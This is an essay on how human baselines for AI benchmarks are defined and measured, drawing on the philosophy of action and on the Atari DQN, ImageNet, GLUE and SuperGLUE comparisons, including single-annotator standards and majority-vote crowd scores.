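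A human baseline could therefore be sound even if Dreyfus is entirely right about skill. Chess has had one for decades. In the rating system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, a player rated R₁ should score an average of 1/(1 + 10^((R₂−R₁)/400)) per game against an opponent rated R₂, counting a draw as half a point. A player rated 200 points higher should therefore score about 76%. The rules of chess define checkmate without telling players how to achieve it, and the system calculates ratings entirely from results, so nobody has to know how a player chooses moves.

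A skill can be tested objectively even when experts can't put it into words. In the 1970s Collins visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a new design of laser. Thornton recounts that no scientist succeeded from written sources alone, and that all who succeeded had got a crucial part of the knowledge through personal contact. Some lasers worked because their builders had copied a short lead from an existing design without knowing that its length mattered. Anyone could check whether a laser fired, even though nobody could have written complete instructions for building one.

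Collins takes from Dreyfus the point that skilled typists slow down if they consciously follow the rules they first learned. Collins replies that this concerns only how humans work, since a machine could type just as fast by scanning each character. Thornton objects that Collins has stopped discussing knowledge and started discussing the task. Benchmarks are deliberately designed to measure the task, so a score of sixty words a minute shows how fast someone types without showing what they know.

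So a benchmark needs more than a record of results, though it doesn't need rules of conduct. In an example from Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), a man goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the man buys margarine when butter is on his list, the mistake is in his shopping, but if the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the record. A record like the detective's is enough to measure what people do, but scoring them also requires a statement of what they should have done, like the shopping list.

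### Winks, twitches and poisoned water

A record of someone's movements may not show what the person is doing. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle imagined two boys who each rapidly contract the lids of their right eyes. One has an involuntary twitch, and the other is signalling to a friend. Geertz retells the story in *Thick Description* and points out that the movements are identical, so a camera couldn't tell them apart. Ryle added a boy who parodies the wink, and who might first practise the parody in front of a mirror. A description of the eyelid movements alone would be the same in every case. Ryle called such a description "thin", and one that identifies the signal or the parody "thick".

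The second boy's movement is a wink largely because of public facts, including the friend who is watching, the understanding between them and what they do next. An observer can find all of this out, though not by measuring eyelids more precisely. Ryle is unlikely to have meant that the difference is hidden inside the boys' heads, because he is best known for attacking the idea of a mind separate from the body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* also presents him as a supposed champion of philosophical behaviourism, which is roughly the view that statements about minds are statements about what people do and are disposed to do.

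Anscombe showed that the problem extends well beyond signals. In her example, a man moving his arm up and down is also operating a pump, filling a house's water tank, and poisoning the people inside, because someone has contaminated the water. All four descriptions may be true of the same movements. But if he doesn't know about the poison, he isn't poisoning anyone intentionally, even though he is pumping intentionally. Anscombe's test is to ask him why he is doing it, in the sense that calls for a reason. If he replies "I didn't know I was doing that", the action wasn't intentional under that description. The American philosopher Donald Davidson built on this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that an action is something a person does that is "intentional under some description".

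Anyone measuring a human baseline has to decide how to describe what the participants did. Suppose a volunteer who is paid by the question clicks on the first option every time. The volunteer has done well at earning money quickly, but hasn't tried to solve the problems. The human baseline will be lower if the testers count these clicks as wrong answers than if they discard them, and they can't decide which to do from the click log alone. They can look at how long each answer took, or add a few questions that anyone paying attention would get right, but they would still be interpreting what the volunteer was doing.

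Still, interpretation is not always doubtful. Anscombe herself thought that the first thing an ordinary observer would say about what someone is doing is usually something the person intends. She was sitting in a chair writing, and any adult from the same world would have known it at a glance. She would have had trouble communicating with an observer who noticed straight away how she was affecting the acoustics of the room but had to work out that she was writing. Observers have to interpret, but in many cases they all interpret in the same way without noticing.

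### Taylor and Davidson on reducing actions to movements

Behaviourist psychologists hoped to avoid interpretation by describing behaviour as stimulus and response. The philosopher Charles Taylor attacked this programme in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964). He argued that people and animals often do something because their goal requires it in the situation as they understand it. Their movements change with the situation while the goal stays the same, so a psychologist who has recorded only movements will find no pattern.

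An experiment that D. A. Macfarlane published in 1930 illustrates the difficulty. Rats trained to swim through a flooded maze could then find their way through it on foot. Swimming and running use different movements, so the rats can't simply have learned a chain of movements. "The way to the food" describes what they had learned much better, but it refers to a goal.

The behaviourist B. F. Skinner's partial answer was to define a response by its effect. In his experiments, any movement that pushed the lever down far enough counted as a lever press, whichever paw the rat used. Most benchmarks also score an effect, such as whether a program passes its tests or a number matches the answer, regardless of how the person got there. This makes scoring reproducible, but somebody still has to choose which effect to count, just as someone watching Anscombe's man could count strokes of the pump, litres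 of water or deaths.

Taylor returned to the subject in *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (1971), where he discussed the hope of basing social science on "brute data", observations that nobody can dispute by offering another interpretation. He allowed that some actions come close. When a chairman asks for those in favour, a raised hand counts as a vote under the rules of the meeting, but the voter's purpose, perhaps to save the party's honour, is open to interpretation. Taylor's larger objection was that voting depends on ideas the participants share, and that researchers take these ideas for granted when they count hands.

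A multiple-choice test closely resembles such a meeting. The instructions make a tick in a box count as an answer, so two markers will hardly ever disagree about what a candidate answered. Test makers have solved the problem of the wink by setting up a small institution in which only one kind of movement matters and its meaning is agreed. But the marks describe only how people behave within that institution, and candidates who have never sat such a test may not know how it works.

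Davidson gave a more general argument in *Mental Events* (1970). It begins with three claims that seem inconsistent. Mental events cause physical ones, as when a decision causes an arm to rise. Whenever one event causes another, some strict law covers them. No strict laws connect events described in mental terms with events described in physical terms. Davidson reconciled these claims by arguing that every mental event that causes a physical one is itself a physical event, and that the strict law covers it under its physical description.

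Most of the argument depends on the third claim. Davidson defended it by looking at how people attribute beliefs and intentions to one another. Suppose a woman writes "5" as the answer to 2 + 2. She may have made a mistake, misread the question as 2 + 3, or been joking. Observers choose the interpretation that makes the best sense of everything else she says and does, and they may revise it later. In doing so, they assume that she is broadly consistent and reasonable. A physical description of her pen's motion requires no such assumption, so Davidson thought that psychological and physical descriptions of her could never correspond exactly.

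If Davidson is right, a scorer would need more than Turing's laws of behaviour, even if scientists found them all. The laws might predict to the millisecond when an eyelid will close, but they wouldn't divide all possible closures into winks and twitches.

But Davidson denied only that there are *strict* laws connecting the mental with the physical, and he accepted that there are rough generalisations. Philosophers such as Jerry Fodor have pointed out that sciences such as geology also have few exceptionless laws, yet geologists can still count landslides. Human baselines are rough generalisations too, and they can still be useful with some misclassified cases if the errors are rare and don't all favour one side. Davidson's argument does rule out a scoring procedure that refers only to physical movements and is guaranteed never to need correction by someone who understands what the people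 were doing.

### Golf swings and greetings

Some actions are much harder to describe by their movements than others. Collins and Kusch (1998), in *The Shape of Actions*, distinguish "mimeomorphic" actions, which people try to do in the same way whenever the situation is the same, from "polimorphic" ones, which people expect to vary with the social context. Swinging a golf club is mimeomorphic and writing a love letter is polimorphic. Copying the visible movements reproduces a mimeomorphic action, but it generally fails for a polimorphic one because the right behaviour will be different next time.

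An observer could check whether a golfer has repeated a good swing by filming both swings and comparing the angle of the club at each moment. Engineers modelled a mechanical golfer, Iron Byron, on the swing of the champion Byron Nelson, and it hit balls in equipment tests for decades without needing to understand golf.

The same behaviour can be a different action in different circumstances, and one action can be carried out through different behaviours. For example, someone greets a colleague at nine o'clock with a nod and a bright "Good morning!", and the colleague smiles. If a machine recorded the words, tone and nod and reproduced them when the two met again at five past nine, the colleague would think it absent-minded or sarcastic. The second meeting calls for a half-smile or nothing. The bright tone would be offensive at the door of a funeral. Silence is sometimes right, but between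 two people who have quarrelled it is a snub, so doing nothing can also be an action.

A single activity can include both mimeomorphic and polimorphic actions. Edgar Whitley explains in *Heard the one about the polimorphic action?* (Times Higher Education, 2000) that balancing on a bicycle is mimeomorphic but riding it through traffic is polimorphic, because the rider has to understand the conventions of other road users. People can also turn one kind into the other. A military salute, for example, is a greeting that an army has made into a fixed movement so that a sergeant can inspect it.

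A fixed scoring key can capture more than mimeomorphic actions, because it can check a result and ignore the movements that produced it. The laser builders worked in different ways and got much of their knowledge from other people, yet the test of success was the same for everyone. Scoring depends on whether something other than the judgement of the people present determines which performances are correct.

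| Task | Do correct performances look alike? | What settles correctness? | What can a fixed key do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golf swing | Yes | The movement, or where the ball goes | Compare measurements |
| Building a laser | No | Whether it fires | Record success or failure |
| Military salute | Yes | The drill manual | Compare with the manual |
| Greeting a colleague | No | The relationship, the place and what has just happened | Cover selected cases |

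The last row allows for selected cases because test makers can choose situations that almost everyone agrees on. No competent adult thinks "Congratulations!" is the right reply to news of a death. Winograd schemas, which Collins mentions as a test of common sense, use this method. In the best-known one, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the question is what "it" refers to. Answering takes some knowledge of the world, but the correct answer can be listed in an answer key. The method's weakness is that it leaves out unclear cases, where some people show better judgement than others.

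An answer key for such cases may also go out of date. *Large language models and scientific discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) gives the example of physicists who chose to ignore a "fringe science" paper on gravitational waves. "Ignore this paper" could have been the correct answer in a test of scientific judgement, but only because of what specialists thought at the time. The test's makers would have to ask them again every few years.

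Collins, De Vries and Bijker (1997) also concluded, in *Ways of going on*, that machines cannot mimic polimorphic actions, while some mimeomorphic ones are merely too complex to mechanise. Language models have refuted the first claim. Conversation is a standard example of polimorphic action, and in Jones and Bergen's experiments most interrogators took a machine to be the human after talking for five minutes. By 2024 Collins had changed his criticism. He acknowledged that language models now go through something much closer to human socialisation, but argued that they lack the early upbringing on which moral understanding depends, and so don't know the difference between truth and falsehood.

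However, a fixed key could score Collins's evidence for this. He asked ChatGPT who he was and got a list of six books. As far as he could tell, one didn't exist, and two were altered versions of titles by other authors. Anyone could check that list against a library catalogue. The distinction between the two types of action was a poor guide to what machines would be able to do, but it is still useful for identifying where scoring needs a judge who knows the social setting.

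### Whether agreement among observers is objective enough

A practical scientist may object that this argument would rule out work psychologists already do. They study winks and greetings by training observers until their reports agree. This objection rests on operationalism, which the physicist Percy Bridgman set out in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927). Bridgman held that a concept means nothing more than the set of operations people use to measure it. Length, for example, is what we get by laying rods end to end. The psychologist Edwin Boring had already written in 1923 that intelligence is what intelligence tests test. On this view, if trained observers follow the same procedure and report the same number of winks, there is nothing more to settle about winks.

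Agreement between observers is informative only if it exceeds what chance would produce. Suppose two observers watch 100 closures of an eyelid, and each calls 90 of them twitches and 10 of them winks. If they had assigned these labels at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed on about 82, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The psychologist Jacob Cohen's statistic κ corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. With 82 agreements κ is zero, and with 96 it is (0.96 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.78.

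When κ is high, the operationalist has a good answer to Ryle and Anscombe. The observers are interpreting, but they interpret alike, which is all a reproducible standard requires. Davidson's argument doesn't undermine this answer, because observers can agree without reducing their judgements to physics. The defence works best where a convention or a physical result leaves little to dispute, as with ticks in boxes, chess moves and whether a laser fires. It can also work for polimorphic actions if the observers belong to the group they are watching.

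Objective description of behaviour fails when observers agree on what happened but are wrong about which ability they have seen. In Berlin in 1904, a horse called Clever Hans answered sums by tapping a hoof, and a commission of experts, who could all count the taps, found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans was right 89% of the time when the questioner knew the answer and 6% of the time when the questioner didn't. The horse had been responding to slight movements that people made as the taps reached the right number. Defining "arithmetic" as tapping correctly under the original conditions, as a strict operationalist could, would not satisfy anyone who wanted to know whether horses can add.

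Observers may also agree because they share a background that the people they are watching lack. On DevelopSense, the software tester Michael Bolton summarises Collins's contrast between driving in the West, where people expect others to follow the rules, and driving in China and India, where they expect the unexpected. Western observers might agree almost perfectly that a driver in Delhi was reckless, while local observers might agree almost perfectly that the same driver was competent. More training for either group would raise its κ without resolving the disagreement between the groups. Outsiders also cannot reliably describe the local norm from a distance. Bolton reports that drivers in China and India deal with this style of traffic without getting upset, but a reader who drives in China replied, "I'm upset all the time."

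Skinner argued in 1945 that a concept is good if it lets a scientist work successfully with the material, even alone. He thought agreement between two people proved much less, and he rejected it as the final criterion. By that standard, Pfungst's description of Hans was better than the commission's because it predicted when the horse would fail.

Bridgman's own position makes it hard to call a machine "human-level" without naming a test. He accepted that measuring a field with rods and measuring the distance to a star with light are different operations, so strictly they define different concepts of length. Physicists can still use one word because the methods give the same answer where both apply. Two reasoning tests with different questions or time limits would likewise define two abilities, and researchers would have to give both tests to the same people to find out whether the results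 correlate.

Collins once took a test of this sort himself. After years among gravitational-wave physicists, he and one of the physicists answered the same set of technical questions, and in 2006 nine researchers in the field tried to identify the physicist's answers. Seven couldn't decide and two chose Collins. The judges were trained, belonged to the right group and knew the subject thoroughly. Their verdict was good evidence that Collins could talk like a physicist, which was all he claimed, but it didn't show that he could do a physicist's practical work, such as building a detector.

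## One person as the standard in Atari games and ImageNet

Video games and photographs raise fewer problems of interpretation than greetings do, because a game has a built-in score and an answer key can list the correct name for each photograph. In 2015, researchers used Atari games and ImageNet photographs to make two of the best-known claims that machines had reached human level. Each claim was based on comparing a machine with one person.

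### DeepMind's games tester

Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind built a program that learned to play 49 games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. The program, called a deep Q-network or DQN, received only the screen's pixels and the score. It learned each game separately, over the equivalent of about 38 days of continuous play.

Mnih and colleagues took their human baseline from one professional games tester, who practised each game for about two hours and then played around twenty rounds of up to five minutes each. They averaged the scores from these rounds. The tester couldn't pause, save or reload, and played without sound because the program had none either.

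A point in one game isn't worth the same as a point in another, so they rescaled the program's score in each game:

100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

Here "random" is the score from pressing buttons at random. The human-normalised score is 0% for random play and 100% for the tester. In Space Invaders, random play earned 148 points, the tester 1,652.3 and DQN 1,975.5, according to the raw scores reprinted in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015). DQN's normalised score was therefore 100 × 1,827.5 / 1,504.3, or about 121%.

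Mnih and colleagues called DQN's level comparable to the tester's. They had set the threshold at 75%, and DQN passed it in 29 of the 49 games. In three of those games (Ice Hockey, Q*bert and H.E.R.O.), DQN scored between 76% and 80%, so a threshold of 80% would have left 26. A true single-person standard would have required 100% in every game. DQN's median was 93.5%, so the tester beat it in more than half of the games. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of exploring a labyrinth, DQN scored zero.

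Some of the highest percentages come from games that the tester played badly. In Boxing, the tester averaged 4.3 points, barely more than the 0.1 from random play, so DQN's 71.8 points became 1,708%. Another player with two hours' practice might have scored 2 or 20, and nobody can tell from one person's results which is more typical.

### World records in place of the tester

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) objected in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* that the tester was far from the best human player. They called the baseline a "beginner", although DeepMind had described the tester as a professional. They replaced this baseline with world records from Twin Galaxies, a video-game records website, which were available for 58 of the games they studied. The median record was about 4,400% on DeepMind's scale.

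When the record replaced the tester's score as 100%, the agents no longer looked superhuman. The record for Space Invaders was 621,535 points, so DQN's score fell from 121% to 0.3%. Rainbow, a stronger successor to DQN, had a median of about 200% against the tester but only 4.2% against the records, and it was superhuman in only two games.

This comparison is unfair in one respect, because the record holders played for hours, whereas DeepMind stopped DQN after five minutes and Rainbow's developers stopped theirs after thirty. Toromanoff and colleagues therefore trained Rainbow again under stricter rules and removed the time limit. Its median rose only from 2.35% at five minutes to 2.83% without a limit, so the limit explains little of the gap. Removing it also gave machines an advantage, since an improved version of Rainbow was still playing Atlantis, Defender and Asteroids after 100 hours,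 which no human player could do.

A table of world records is a pooled standard, because each score comes from whoever has done best at that game. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) calls records "more representative for the human level" than the usual baseline. Records represent the human limit much better than that baseline does, but almost nobody reaches them. A program could beat every amateur in the world at Space Invaders and still score 5% on this scale.

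Even the ordinary human baseline changed between papers. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) uses a second set of human scores, which differs from the first in some games. In Beam Rider, the human score rises from 5,774.7 to 16,926.5, which lowers DQN's result from 120% to 39%. In Ms. Pac-Man, the later human score, which appears in other papers, is less than half the earlier one. Toromanoff and colleagues print figures from the later set but credit them to Mnih's paper. By then, researchers were copying human scores from paper to paper, and it was easy to lose track of who had played.

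In *Agent57*, Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) reported that DeepMind's program of that name was the first to beat the "standard human benchmark" in all 57 games of an enlarged Atari set. That benchmark was the later set of scores, under the heading "Average Human". They accepted that it might underestimate what people can do, but defended it as a measure of "reasonable performance".

Agent57 came much closer than DQN to meeting a single-person standard. An earlier DeepMind program, MuZero, had a higher median score (2,382% against 1,933%) but failed completely at a few games, such as Venture. To expose such failures, Badia and colleagues also reported a capped score, which counts anything above 100% as 100% so that very high scores at some games cannot make up for low scores at others. MuZero averaged 90% on this measure and Agent57 averaged 100%.

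Skiing was the last game in which Agent57 passed the human baseline, after 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play at 60 frames a second. It scored −4,202.6, give or take 608, against the human −4,336.9. The margin is thin, especially as Badia and colleagues reported the best average reached at any point in training. In Montezuma's Revenge, Agent57 scored 9,352, about twice the human baseline and less than 1% of the world record.

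Researchers still use the scale. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) reports human-normalised scores for the 57 games to compare four learning algorithms. This use is sensible because comparing algorithms requires a common unit more than a fair measure of human ability. Any fixed number would do as the unit if everyone used the same one.

### The 5.1% error rate on ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs. From 2010 its creators ran an annual contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, including more than a hundred breeds of dog. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and its "top-5 error" was the share of photographs for which none of the five matched the label. The winning error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 6.7% in 2014, when Google's GoogLeNet won.

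For comparison with that figure, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, had people do the same task. Untrained people found it extremely hard, mostly because they didn't know which categories existed, so the organisers relied on two annotators who had practised. The annotators worked from a list of all 1,000 categories, each with 13 example pictures, and took about a minute per photograph.

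| | Practice images | Test images | Human error | GoogLeNet's error on the same images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 500 | 1,500 | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Second annotator | 100 | 258 | 12.0% | 5.8% |

The first annotator's 5.1% error rate became known as human performance on ImageNet. Russakovsky and colleagues claimed only that "a trained human annotator" could outperform GoogLeNet. They calculated that chance alone would produce a lead this large only about 2% of the time (p = 0.022). This calculation treats the photographs as the random sample, so it supports predicting that the first annotator would also beat GoogLeNet on other photographs, but not that other people would. The second annotator, who had a fifth of the practice, did much worse than GoogLeNet.

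In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) announced the first program to surpass human-level performance on ImageNet, with an error of 4.94%. Its lead over the first annotator, whose error was 5.1%, was 0.16 percentage points, or two or three photographs out of 1,500. The standard error of the annotator's result is √(0.051 × 0.949 / 1,500), or about 0.6 points, so the two were effectively level. Although its subtitle is "Surpassing Human-Level Performance on ImageNet Classification", the paper explains where the 5.1% came from and warns that the result does not mean that machines recognise objects better than people in general.

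### Five labellers and a corrected answer key

The contest's answer key gave one label per photograph, although many photographs show several things. A picture labelled "picket fence" might have a bride and groom standing in front of it. Allowing five guesses partly fixed this, but it made other distinctions too easy. ImageNet has five categories of turtle, so a program that recognises a turtle can name all five and be sure of a point.

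Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, spent a year on a better comparison. Three of them first recorded every label they judged correct for each of 40,683 photographs. They and two colleagues then trained for about two months, wrote a 400-page guide to the categories and consulted a dog-show judge. All five then labelled 2,000 photographs, with one guess per photograph. Half came from the original collection and half from ImageNetV2, a newer set assembled by the same method.

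| | Original photographs | Newer photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller A | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Labeller B | 94.7% | 93.9% |
| Labeller C | 96.2% | 96.7% |
| Labeller D | 95.7% | 94.8% |
| Labeller E | 97.3% | 96.5% |
| Best model of 2020 | 95.5% | 89.6% |

On the original photographs, the best model was more accurate than two of the labellers and less accurate than the other three, so a study with only one labeller could have put either the human or the model ahead. On the newer photographs, all five labellers were more accurate than the model. According to Shankar and colleagues, the labellers were also 3 to 9 percentage points more accurate than the models of early 2015, when the claims of superhuman accuracy began. The labellers still had trouble classifying dogs. With all animals left out, every labeller scored at least 97% on the original photographs, against 95% for the model.

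The people who took the test also worked on its answer key, which could have favoured them. Labellers A, B and C had seen the test photographs before, though they took a six-month break before the test. D and E had not seen them and still did slightly better than the best model, which suggests that memory doesn't explain the result. All five then helped to review the final key, without being shown which answers were their own.

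Shankar and colleagues changed the scoring rule, gave people far more training and let them consult 100 example pictures per category instead of 13, so their findings don't prove that anyone miscounted in 2014. The 2015 comparison was reproducible, in that anyone could check the program's error against the published 5.1%, but not robust, since a reasonable change in training and scoring reversed the result.

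Models have since caught up with Labeller E as well. *When does dough become a bagel?* reports accuracies above 97% on photographs with several accepted labels, and finds that nearly half of the answers still scored as mistakes were correct but missing from the key. The key is still changing. Russakovsky and colleagues judged about 0.3% of their 1,500 photographs to be wrongly labelled. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, put the share at about 12% in a different part of the collection. With labels this unreliable, a difference of a fraction of a percentage point between a person and a machine means very little.

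The original figure is still cited despite these corrections. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the error of "a trained human" as about 5%. It names ResNet, which won the 2015 contest with an error of 3.57%, as the first program to beat that human, but an earlier program by the same team had already done so. It doesn't mention that the trained human was one annotator, or that a second one had an error of 12%.

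### One careful person as a milestone

The best defence of using one person is that good human data take a long time to collect. DeepMind's tester practised each of 49 games for two hours and then played it for up to 100 minutes for a score, a total of as much as 180 hours. The first ImageNet annotator needed about 25 hours for the test photographs alone. Shankar and colleagues spent a median of 36 hours each on labelling, and they tested only themselves because they found it hard to persuade anyone else to put in the time.

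One careful person may also be enough if machines are improving fast, since a somewhat different person would move the milestone only a little. The 2014 experiment gives a rough check on how far, because Russakovsky and colleagues also estimated a pooled standard from 204 photographs that both annotators had labelled, counting an answer as correct if either was right.

| Human standard | Top-5 error | First contest winner to beat it |
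|---|---|---|
| Second annotator | 12.0% | 2013 |
| First annotator | 5.1% | 2015 |
| Either annotator correct | 2.4% | 2017 |

The dates are approximate because the three sets of photographs were not equally difficult. A four-year range is acceptable to a historian of technology, and one person's 5.1% error rate fairly marks its middle. The range is much less acceptable to anyone who wants to know whether a machine can replace human labellers this year.

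A single-person standard also has the advantage that someone has met it. DeepMind's tester played all 49 games, so a program that matched the tester in every one would have a range of skills that one person is known to have had.

Testing one person gives no information about how much people differ. The usual estimate of variance is Σ(x − x̄)² / (n − 1), where x̄ is the average of n people's scores, and with n = 1 it requires dividing by zero. Testing the same person on more games or photographs doesn't help, because it only measures that person more precisely. The calculation is possible with Shankar's five labellers, who averaged 95.2% on the original photographs with a standard deviation of 2.0 points. The best model, at 95.5%, was therefore about as good as the average labeller. The standard deviation probably understates how much people vary, since five researchers who trained together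 and wrote a 400-page guide are likely to differ less than five strangers.

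## A majority vote of crowd workers as the standard in GLUE and SuperGLUE

GLUE and SuperGLUE are two collections of English-language tests that researchers used to rank language models between 2018 and 2021. Their human scores came from many people, but on most of the tests the researchers combined several people's answers to each question by majority vote and scored only the winning answer. The human scores on those tests therefore reflect the performance of a group and don't show how much individuals differ.

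### Nangia and Bowman's crowd workers

GLUE has nine tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence is grammatical, whether one sentence follows from another, or whether two questions mean the same thing. A system's overall score is its average across the tasks.

In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) found a human score by hiring crowd workers, who do small online jobs for pay, through a platform called Hybrid. For each task, a worker read brief instructions and answered 20 practice questions, checking the correct answers as they went. Workers who got fewer than 65% right could not continue. The others earned about $17 an hour on average for the main work. Nangia and Bowman drew 500 questions at random from each test (145 from the smallest), had five workers answer each question and used the most common answer. For the one task that asked for a numerical rating, they used the average.

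The workers' votes scored 87.1, compared with 83.9 for the best system of May 2019. By early July another system had reached 88.4.

Machines were already ahead on three of the nine tasks. The widest gap was on pairs of questions from the website Quora, where the workers' votes were 80.4% accurate and the best system 89.6%. The workers had seen 20 examples and the machines 364,000, which mattered because the labels are hard to predict. For instance, the answer key counts "How do you prepare for a job interview?" and "How do I prepare for my first job interview?" as the same question. When Nangia and Bowman trained Google's model BERT on only 1,000 examples, its accuracy fell from 89.3% to 77.8%, below the workers'. They had good reason to call their human score conservative, because five linguistics doctoral students had scored 71.3 by majority vote on the grammar task, against the crowd workers'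 66.4.

### SuperGLUE and January 2021

Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) soon built a harder collection, *SuperGLUE*. They looked for tasks that most college-educated English speakers could do but current systems could not. They took the human scores for four of the eight tasks from earlier papers. For the rest, they hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk at about $23.75 an hour and gave them up to 30 practice questions. Only workers who scored at or above the median in practice went on to the test, which usually had 100 questions per task. Five workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted.

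The resulting human baseline was 89.8, nearly 20 points above the best BERT-based system. Some of that lead came from the choice of tasks, because Wang and colleagues left out candidates on which BERT had beaten the workers or come close. On one of these, a paraphrase test, BERT scored 91.9% and the workers 84%.

Google's T5 + Meena scored 90.2 on SuperGLUE on 5 January 2021, and Microsoft's DeBERTa scored 90.3 a day later, according to Endicott in *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test*. A note on the paper *DeBERTa* (2020) says the model first passed the human score slightly earlier, in December. AI Index (2021), an annual report on AI, pointed out that passing the human score on average did not mean passing it on every task. Microsoft's team wrote that DeBERTa was "by no means" at the human level of language understanding, as VentureBeat reported.

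### How a vote beats the voters

Suppose that five people answer a yes-or-no question independently and that each has an 80% chance of being right. Their vote is right if at least three of them are, which has a probability of

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

A machine that scores 90% would therefore score below the "human" baseline but above the typical participant. Voting lowers accuracy on questions that most people get wrong. If each person has a 40% chance of being right, the majority vote is right 32% of the time.

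Using a majority vote for every human score could have changed the result in January 2021, when Google and Microsoft passed SuperGLUE's human baseline. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (NLU is natural language understanding), describe how researchers obtained each of those scores. In one task, Word-in-Context, people decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its human score of 80% is an average of individual scores rather than the score of a majority vote. A majority vote of five such people would have scored about 94% if their errors were independent. Because the task counts for an eighth of the total, the human baseline would then have been about 91.6, and neither Google nor Microsoft would have passed it.

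People's errors are rarely independent, though, because the same wording can mislead many of them. Suppose everybody gets the same tenth of the questions wrong, and each person makes enough independent errors on the rest to score 80% overall. The vote then scores about 89%, and adding voters cannot raise it above 90%. If everyone makes the same errors on all the questions, the vote scores 80%, the same as each voter.

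If the human score on Word-in-Context had been 89%, the overall human baseline would still have been about 90.9, above both systems. But people may share even more of their errors on this task. Declerck and colleagues asked 25 people at a conference six of its questions, and on three of them the majority disagreed with the answer key. For example, the key says "line" means the same in "the line was dead" and "a dedicated line", but 14 of the 25 disagreed. Six questions are too few to estimate how often this happens, but more voters would not have helped on those three.

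Panels of language models that grade text have the same weakness. The title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) suggests how much correlated errors can reduce the number of effective votes. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) add that judges may agree because they recognise quality or because they share blind spots, and that agreement alone isn't enough to tell which.

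### An answer key made of other people's answers

These answers are "errors" only if the answer key is right, and in many of the tasks the key also consists of human judgements. In tests of inference, the correct answer is defined as what a person reading the first sentence would typically conclude about the second, and researchers find this out by asking people. No physical test can settle it, as one can settle whether a laser fires. On these tasks, the human baseline therefore measures how often one group of people agrees with another.

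Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, checked how closely two such groups match. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five collections and asked 50 people per pair to rate on a slider how likely the second sentence was, given the first. Removing unreliable raters left 496 pairs with about 39 ratings each. They then converted the ratings into labels and compared the majority label with the original key. On MNLI, also a GLUE task, the new majority matched the key for 71% of the pairs, while BERT, trained on other MNLI answers, matched it for 82%.

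Part of the mismatch may come from converting slider positions into labels. Still, BERT's advantage over a few dozen native speakers more likely came from learning the labelling habits of the people who made the key than from understanding the sentences better.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski mainly wanted to know whether disagreement disappears with enough raters. If people differ only through carelessness, their ratings should form one cluster around the true answer. For each pair of sentences, they fitted a single bell curve and a mixture of several to most of the ratings, then tested which better predicted the ten ratings they had held back. Most pairs had one cluster, but about 20% had a substantial second one. For example, raters disagreed about whether "swatting" something has to be forceful. Showing people a whole paragraph instead of a sentence increased the disagreement, although the extra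 reading may have tired them.

A split of this kind can make a machine look superhuman. Suppose 60% of people read a sentence one way and 40% the other. A majority vote of five people will choose the more popular reading about 68% of the time. If one group of five sets the answer key and another sets the human baseline, they will agree only 57% of the time (0.68² + 0.32²). A machine that always gives the more popular answer will match the key 68% of the time. If a fifth of a test consisted of such questions and people agreed on everything else, the machine would lead by 2.3 points without understanding anything better, a larger lead than DeBERTa's half a point on SuperGLUE.

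Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that researchers should treat such splits as information. Her term "human label variation" covers plausible differences between people's answers, but not errors such as lapses of attention. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that two differing answers can't both be right. A single majority label makes sense for "Does this image contain a bird?" but often not for "Is this comment toxic?". It also works poorly for indirect replies, such as "I'm just mad at my agent" from someone asked whether everything is all right. Plank asks researchers to publish every annotator's answers and to compare models with the full distribution, though she admits that separating errors from real variation is difficult.

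For one SuperGLUE task, Wang and colleagues used only those items from a collection called CommitmentBank on which more than 80% of annotators had agreed. Like the makers of Winograd schemas, they made the answer key more reproducible by leaving out unclear cases.

### Unequal tests, unequal pay and faulty labels

Declerck and colleagues also found that people and machines had often answered different sets of questions. In seven of the ten tasks (eight that count towards the score and two diagnostic ones), people had answered only 3% to 40% of the test questions. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the human score of 89.0% came from 100 of the 3,245 questions. Its standard error is √(0.89 × 0.11 / 100), or about 3.1 percentage points, so the best system's lead of 3.4 points could easily be due to chance.

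Crowd workers' pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one reading task to $23.75 on the tasks that Wang and colleagues ran. The makers of another task did not report what they paid. Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay may have lowered some human scores, though they didn't test this.

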